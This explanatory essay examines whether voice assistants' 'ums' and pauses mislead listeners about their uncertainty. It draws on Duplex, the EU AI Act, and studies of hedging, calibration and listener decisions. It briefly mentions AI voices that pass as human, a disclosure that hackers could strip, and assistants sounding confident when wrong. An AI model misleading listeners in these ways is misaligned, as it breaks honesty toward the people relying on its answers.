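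There is some evidence that people respond socially to voices they know to be artificial. In the open letter *Dear Apple, I hate your new AI assistant*, Barico complains that the company's telephone assistant, with its "okaaaaaay" and "hang with me", gave her the urge to say please and thank you to a machine. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes research which found that people enjoyed voice assistants more when they sounded human, and that this enjoyment made the security risks seem smaller. Neither source is about "um", but both suggest that a human manner still affects people who know the voice is artificial.

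In KQED's *Google's New Phone Assistant Sounds Eerily Human. Is That a Good Thing?*, Ahmed Banafa of San José State University doubted that everyone would understand the announcement "I'm a robot" and worried that a hacker could remove it.

Even an announcement that the listener understands can stop being true during a call. Gruber quotes a Wired reporter who confused Duplex with questions about allergies and high chairs and did not realize that a human operator had finished the booking. In 2019, The Sunday Guardian's *Google’s Duplex uses AI to mimic humans (sometimes)* reported that about 25% of Duplex calls started with a human, and that a human intervened in about 15% of the others. People therefore took part in about 36% of calls. A restaurant worker who had learned to ignore Duplex's "ums" might ignore a human operator's too.

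### Should machines sound like machines?

A robotic voice would remind listeners throughout the call that they were talking to a machine. Croucher (2026) argues in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, a Newsweek article about Dessa, that such a voice protected people because they knew instantly that nobody was there. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* had already proposed that listeners should be able to identify an AI by its voice.

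Croucher accepts that lifelike voices could make films and other productions cheaper, make health hotlines easier for elderly callers, and comfort lonely people. His main worry is fraud, because a warm voice that reassures elderly callers will also lower their guard when a criminal uses it. Software that can talk endlessly also makes it practical to try the same scam on everyone, including people who will probably see through it.

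This argument weakens one of Google's defences. Huffman told KQED that Duplex's "ums" and "ahs" signalled to restaurants that the call was not a scam. Once scammers can produce the same sounds, the sounds no longer help restaurants tell a genuine call from a scam, and scammers are unlikely to announce that they are using AI. Croucher notes that the FBI advises people to listen for tone and word choice to spot a cloned voice, and that companies are building models like Dessa to pass that test. He has more confidence in the FBI's other suggestion, that families agree on a secret word.

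A robotic voice would do less to prevent the traveller's mistake. Students heard doubt in the fruit-naming robot's "äh" even though they knew it was a robot. The traveller could likewise know throughout the call that he was talking to a machine and still interpret a four-second silence as doubt.

To correct that belief, a notice would have to mention the hesitation itself, with a sentence such as "My pauses don't show how sure I am." The company would need to test its system before using that sentence. The sentence is true of decorative hesitation but might have been false of Duplex, which usually sounded more hesitant when it relied on a rough guess.

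### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with people's beliefs about who is speaking. Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told clearly, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. This does not apply when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The opening Duplex used in June 2018 would probably comply. Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect. Neither duty covers what a pause implies about an answer.

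Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, could in principle cover a misleading pause. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

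The three minutes the traveller wastes at the departures board are not significant harm. The case would be stronger if an assistant paused before every investment recommendation to make its advice seem considered, and customers lost their savings as a result. A regulator would still have to show that the pause appreciably impaired customers' decisions. That would be difficult on present evidence, since longer waits made a chatbot's replies seem only slightly more thoughtful and had no significant effect on trust. If the assistant had learned its pauses from recordings, the company could also argue that it had not "purposefully" used a deceptive technique. The regulator could reply that the article covers a technique's effects as well as its aims.

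## Can a machine's hesitation be made to track its uncertainty?

A company whose assistant misleads people by saying "um" could remove the sound, or it could make the sound accurate by tying it to the chance that the answer is wrong. That would take four steps:

1. Estimate the chance that the answer is wrong.
2. Correct the estimate using earlier answers that turned out to be right or wrong.
3. Choose a vocal cue that should make listeners doubt the answer by the corrected amount.
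4. Play the result to listeners and check that they do.

The simulated voice-dialling system described earlier worked roughly this way, hesitating more when its confidence in a name was lower. But that confidence was about whether it had recognised the name correctly, whereas an assistant that answers questions has to estimate whether a fact is true.

### One answer, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. The traveller asks which platform the York train leaves from. Before speaking, the assistant generates 20 answers. Platform 4 appears in fourteen of them, platform 7 in four and platform 9 in two. The most common answer makes up 70% of the answers, so the first estimate of the chance of error is 30%.

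However, answers can agree and still be wrong. The company has a record of 500 earlier answers with about 70% support, and only 275 of them were right, so the corrected chance of error is 45%. With a sample of 500, that figure is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. The correction also works only if the earlier questions were similar, so a record of trivia questions would be a poor guide to questions about platforms.

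The company also needs to know how listeners interpret each cue, so it has played recordings to a group of them and asked how likely each answer was to be wrong.

| Delivery of "platform four" | Average chance of error, according to listeners |
|---|---|
| Fluent | 10% |
| One-second pause first | 18% |
| "Um" first | 25% |
| "Um", a one-second pause and rising pitch | 35% |

The assistant uses the last version because it comes closest to 45%. A new group of listeners then puts the chance of error at 33%, which is 12 points too low. That estimate is still high enough to make the traveller check the board if he does so whenever the chance of error is above 15%. If his threshold is 40%, he won't check, though the 45% chance of error warrants it, and the assistant would have to add words such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's platform four."

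Real voices may have a similar limit, since an "uh" in the Dutch quiz reflected only slight doubt, and adding a long pause to the fruit-naming robot's "äh" had no significant further effect. A designer may therefore get only two or three distinguishable levels of doubt from these cues.

### Do models hedge when they are wrong?

Generating 20 answers to every question takes a lot of computing, and the traveller has to wait while the assistant does it. Using the probabilities that a model assigns to its words takes less, but many commercial services hide them. A third option is to use the hedges in the model's written reply. If the reply includes "possibly platform four", the software that voices it could add an "um". This works only if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones.

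Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested this on written answers to factual questions. They collected people's ratings of how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, then trained a small program to predict the ratings. It scored a full set of test answers in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes. A program that fast could plausibly run inside a voice assistant.

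They used two measures. The first, expected calibration error, compares confidence with accuracy. If a model expresses 90% confidence in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap is 0.3. The measure averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and a score of 0 is perfect. The second, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The imaginary clerk who hesitated before 20% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones would score 0.70.

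The table shows results for four models on SimpleQA, the set of hard questions mentioned earlier. The researchers asked each question either on its own or with an instruction to hedge when unsure.

| Model | Calibration error, question only | Calibration error, told to hedge | AUROC, question only | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
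| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the clerk would, while GPT-5 was barely better than chance. But Tao and colleagues counted refusals to answer as zero confidence when they calculated AUROC, so some of the separation may come from "I don't know" rather than from hedged answers, the ones a hesitant voice would deliver.

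Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made its hedging more reliable. In a voice assistant, that would mean a longer silence before the answer, which the traveller might take as doubt.

### Matching words to internal uncertainty

A hedge can match a model's internal uncertainty without matching its accuracy. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, studied the first kind of match, which they call faithfulness. For each claim in a reply, they estimated the model's confidence from how consistently 20 further replies supported it. Another language model rated how decisively the claim was worded, from 0 to 1. These ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 with people's own. The score for a reply is:

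faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

If 70% of the further replies support "platform four" and the assistant states it flatly, the answer's decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.7. If the assistant hedges by the right amount, the faithfulness is 1.

The researchers then averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because its score at each confidence level equals that level. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models they tested averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten sets of questions. Many replies contained no hedges, even when the model's answers were inconsistent.

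Simple instructions raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even when the researchers chose the best instruction for each model and set of questions. Their own method uses longer instructions that describe the model as good at judging its own uncertainty and give examples of hedged language. On one set of questions, this method raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75.

They also tried letting five models use filler words to signal uncertainty, which is the closest written equivalent of a meaningful "um". This raised faithfulness by 0.02 to 0.08 compared with a basic instruction to express uncertainty. Promising the models a reward for matching their wording to their confidence worked about as well, so fillers had no obvious advantage. The score covers the wording of the whole claim, so it cannot show whether the fillers appeared in the right places.

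Even if the assistant's hesitation matched its internal uncertainty perfectly, some errors would go unmarked. Suppose the station has moved the York train to platform six, but the assistant has only the old timetable and answers "platform four" 20 times out of 20. Its internal uncertainty is low, so it would sound certain and be wrong. Correcting the uncertainty estimate against known outcomes would help only a little, because the company might find that 8% of unanimous answers are wrong without being able to tell which ones.

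Liu and colleagues found that faithfulness was only weakly or moderately related to calibration in most of their models. Two methods designed to make confidence match accuracy reduced faithfulness sharply, to below 0.3. A company therefore has to check separately whether its assistant's wording matches the assistant's internal uncertainty and whether that uncertainty predicts errors.

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while giving them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The roles changed how often the models hedged and how well their expressed uncertainty matched their accuracy, with calibration errors of up to 44%. A hotel that tells its assistant to act like a relaxed receptionist therefore cannot assume that corrections measured without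 that instruction still apply.

### Training a model to show doubt

Instructions can only bring out doubt a model can already express, but training can strengthen the connection between doubt and error. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a model to state a confidence *p* between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one.

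This reward favours honest reports. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability *q*, the average reward is:

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*qp* − *p*²

That is highest when *p* equals *q*. The platform answer has a 55% chance of being right, so stating 55% earns about 0.30 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.10.

Training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with more than 70% stated confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

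A score like this is available only after the model has settled on an answer. A voice assistant that starts talking immediately would get the score too late to put an "um" in front of the answer. It could wait for the score, but the silence before it spoke would be longer.

The same researchers trained a model to write the word "uncertain" whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The reward was 5 for a right answer without this marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Because the marker appears during the reasoning, software could turn it into an "um" before the answer is ready.

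In a related test, the researchers combined the marker with a program that uses the model's internal state to determine whether to look for more evidence. The combination flagged 88% of the wrong answers, and 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The second figure is high partly because the trained model was wrong about 71% of the time across the six sets of questions, so even flags placed at random would mostly have fallen on wrong answers.

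Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to express uncertainty in its wording. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions, measured how much the answers differed in meaning and converted the result into one of five levels of uncertainty. Larger models then wrote answers worded for each level, and 8,000 of these served as training examples. Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA.

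The sampling took place during training, so the finished model can hedge without first generating ten answers. A spoken version could replace the written examples with recordings that have five levels of hesitation. The researchers mention intonation, pitch and hesitation as natural signs of uncertainty that current approaches mostly don't capture.

### Correcting the number or changing the cue

People and models can use the same words for different levels of doubt. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human estimates of the probability expressed by 115 words and phrases, such as 50% for "toss-up". They tested whether these values could predict when two models' hedged answers were wrong. The values predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance when GPT-4o answered a set of school maths problems.

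The researchers then replaced the human values with the ones that best predicted which of the models' answers were right. They report that, with these new values, a single hedged answer predicts errors about as well as methods that need several sampled answers.

This is useful when software reads the hedge, because software can look up the new value. It does not help the traveller, who interprets the hedge himself. Suppose the answers a model introduces with "very likely" are right only 60% of the time. An engineer can record 60% next to the phrase, but the traveller will still hear it as near certainty, so the assistant has to use a weaker phrase. Likewise, once the company knows how often the answers that follow an "um" are wrong, it must choose a delivery that listeners associate with that error rate.

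### Do listeners act on what they hear?

People may not act on a cue even if it sounds doubtful. In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) tested spoken uncertainty by having participants decide whether to salt icy roads. Participants had an imaginary budget of $12,000 for 12 nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $3,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Participants earned a small bonus for the money they had left.

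In the first experiment, 109 people received the temperature forecasts as synthetic speech, text or charts. They trusted the spoken forecasts most, rating them 9 to 17% higher than the text and 6 to 14% higher than the charts. But people who heard the forecasts took more risks than those who saw charts, leaving the roads unsalted more often. Each format also had a version that expressed more doubt. In the spoken one, the voice used words such as "might", paused for 0.2 seconds before each number, and slowed down and lowered its pitch slightly on the numbers and hedges. The more doubtful versions had no measurable effect on decisions.

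The second experiment tested five levels of spoken uncertainty on 128 people, ranging from plain wording and delivery to hedged wording spoken slowly with the intonation of a question. In pilot tests, people had ranked pauses and questioning intonation as making a forecast sound less definite. Yet the level of uncertainty had no significant effect on participants' decisions, their confidence in those decisions or their trust in the forecast. The tendency to take more risks with speech did not recur here, but it did in the later experiment by Stokes and colleagues with six synthetic voices.

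People may therefore notice that a voice sounds unsure without changing what they do. But this result may not apply directly to the traveller, because the forecasts stated the likely temperature and the range around it, which gave listeners better information about the uncertainty than a pause could. The voice also did not say "um". And with an average of only about 26 people for each spoken version, the second experiment could have missed a modest effect.

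The most important difference is that each person heard the same manner of speaking on all 12 nights. The delivery could not help them tell a doubtful forecast from a safe one, so it was decorative by the definition used here. The experiment with six voices had the same limitation, because every voice used the same pauses and slowing. The ideal experiment described earlier avoids this by having each listener hear both fluent and hesitant answers. Researchers could use it to compare how many errors people catch when a voice hesitates mostly before errors, hesitates at random or speaks fluently.

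Hesitation can also help people for reasons unrelated to doubt. Researchers built a dialogue system that hesitated when its user looked away and continued when the user looked back. Their results indicated that the hesitations could improve task performance but needed careful design to avoid making the system less likeable. In earlier studies of a similar idea, users found an agent less friendly when it interrupted itself with silence.

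The dialogue system's hesitations tracked the user's attention, so its results do not show that hesitations tied to the system's uncertainty would work. But they suggest a voice can become more useful while becoming less pleasant. A company that looked only at customer satisfaction might therefore remove an "um" that accurately signaled uncertainty and helped people avoid mistakes.

### Comparing the alternatives

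A company has other ways to deal with the problem. The table compares four options.

| Option | What it can tell the listener | How finely it can show doubt | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Um" tied to estimated error | That this answer needs checking | Perhaps two or three levels | Listeners may attribute it to another cause |
| Doubt in words | That the answer is doubtful, and why | Many levels, but loosely | Takes longer to say |
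| Tone during processing | That the assistant is still working | None | Less appealing than a voice that seems to think |
| No fillers in factual answers | Nothing about doubt | None | Doubtful answers sound certain |

The evidence is strongest for words, because written hedges made people's answers more accurate in the medical-question experiment described earlier. Words can also tell the listener what to check. A traveller who hears "The timetable has platform four, but I can't see today's changes" knows to check the board for a platform change. Ulmer and colleagues recommend that models explain why they are uncertain, but warn that such explanations are hard to get right.

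Words are also less precise than they seem. Ulmer and colleagues review research in which people used and interpreted "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. In one study, participants judged "possible" deafness more likely than "possible" insomnia, although the two were equally common. A phrase that conveys the right probability for platforms may therefore exaggerate the risk of a disease.

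Percentages would leave less room for interpretation. But Ulmer and colleagues caution that they can suggest more precision than a model's estimate warrants. "There is a 45% chance that I'm wrong" would also sound odd coming from a ticket office. People usually take round numbers as approximate, so "it's about fifty-fifty" might be a reasonable compromise.

A processing tone solves a different problem by showing the traveller that the line is open. People don't make tones when they are unsure of an answer, so he has less reason to take one as a sign of doubt. However, people may like a tone less than acted thinking, which most participants preferred in the virtual-reality experiments.

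Removing fillers from factual answers is the simplest option, but it doesn't address the misplaced confidence in fluent answers described earlier. A company that removes the "ums" would still need its assistant to say when it is unsure of an answer. An assistant could combine the tone, fluent delivery and explicit statements of doubt.

### One cue for one meaning

The main objection to having an assistant say "um" only before doubtful answers is that the sound is ambiguous. A listener may think the connection is slow or the software is having trouble pronouncing a name, and would then ignore an accurate warning.

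Defenders can reply that a machine could hesitate more consistently than a person. People cannot help pausing to search for words, but a designer can reserve "um" for doubt, use a tone to signal processing and leave out fillers that merely sound friendly. Ulmer and colleagues make a similar case for written language, arguing that models should use the same expressions for the same degree of confidence, as individual people tend to do.

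An "um" predicts errors much better when an assistant uses it consistently. Suppose an assistant follows the clerk's pattern and says "um" before 280 of 1,000 answers, and 120 of those 280 are wrong. The chance of error after an "um" is 43%. Now suppose the company also uses "um" to cover slow connections, which adds it at random to 200 of the 720 fluent answers. About 22 of those 200 are wrong, so the chance of error after an "um" falls to 142 out of 480, or 30%. The doubtful answers are still as likely to be wrong, but the traveller can no longer tell them from answers that were only delayed by the connection.

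The rule is easier to follow in some systems than in others. When one program writes the reply and another reads it aloud, a designer can control most of the "ums", though a speech model like Bark may add its own. A speech-to-speech model that learned its hesitations from people would also hesitate for reasons other than uncertainty, and the company would have to train out those hesitations or detect and remove them. It is harder to reserve silence for uncertainty, because every assistant sometimes has to wait for a network or a database. A tone can signal a long wait but would be irritating before every short one.

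Even if an assistant follows a perfectly consistent rule for when to say "um", its listeners may not know the rule. The traveller has heard people say "um" for many reasons, and another company's assistant may say it at random. He could learn the rule from experience, but only with feedback on many answers. It would be quicker for the company to have the assistant tell him, "When I say 'um', please check my answer." But he would have to remember this, and if he is calling a telephone enquiry line, he may never use the service again.

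Putting the doubt in words removes most of the ambiguity. When an assistant says "Um, I'm not sure, but I think it's platform four", the traveller can tell why it hesitated. The "um" may still help by giving him a moment's warning before the answer, or it may add nothing. A company could test this by playing some callers the sentence with the "um" and others the sentence without it. If both groups check the same answers, the company can leave the "um" out.
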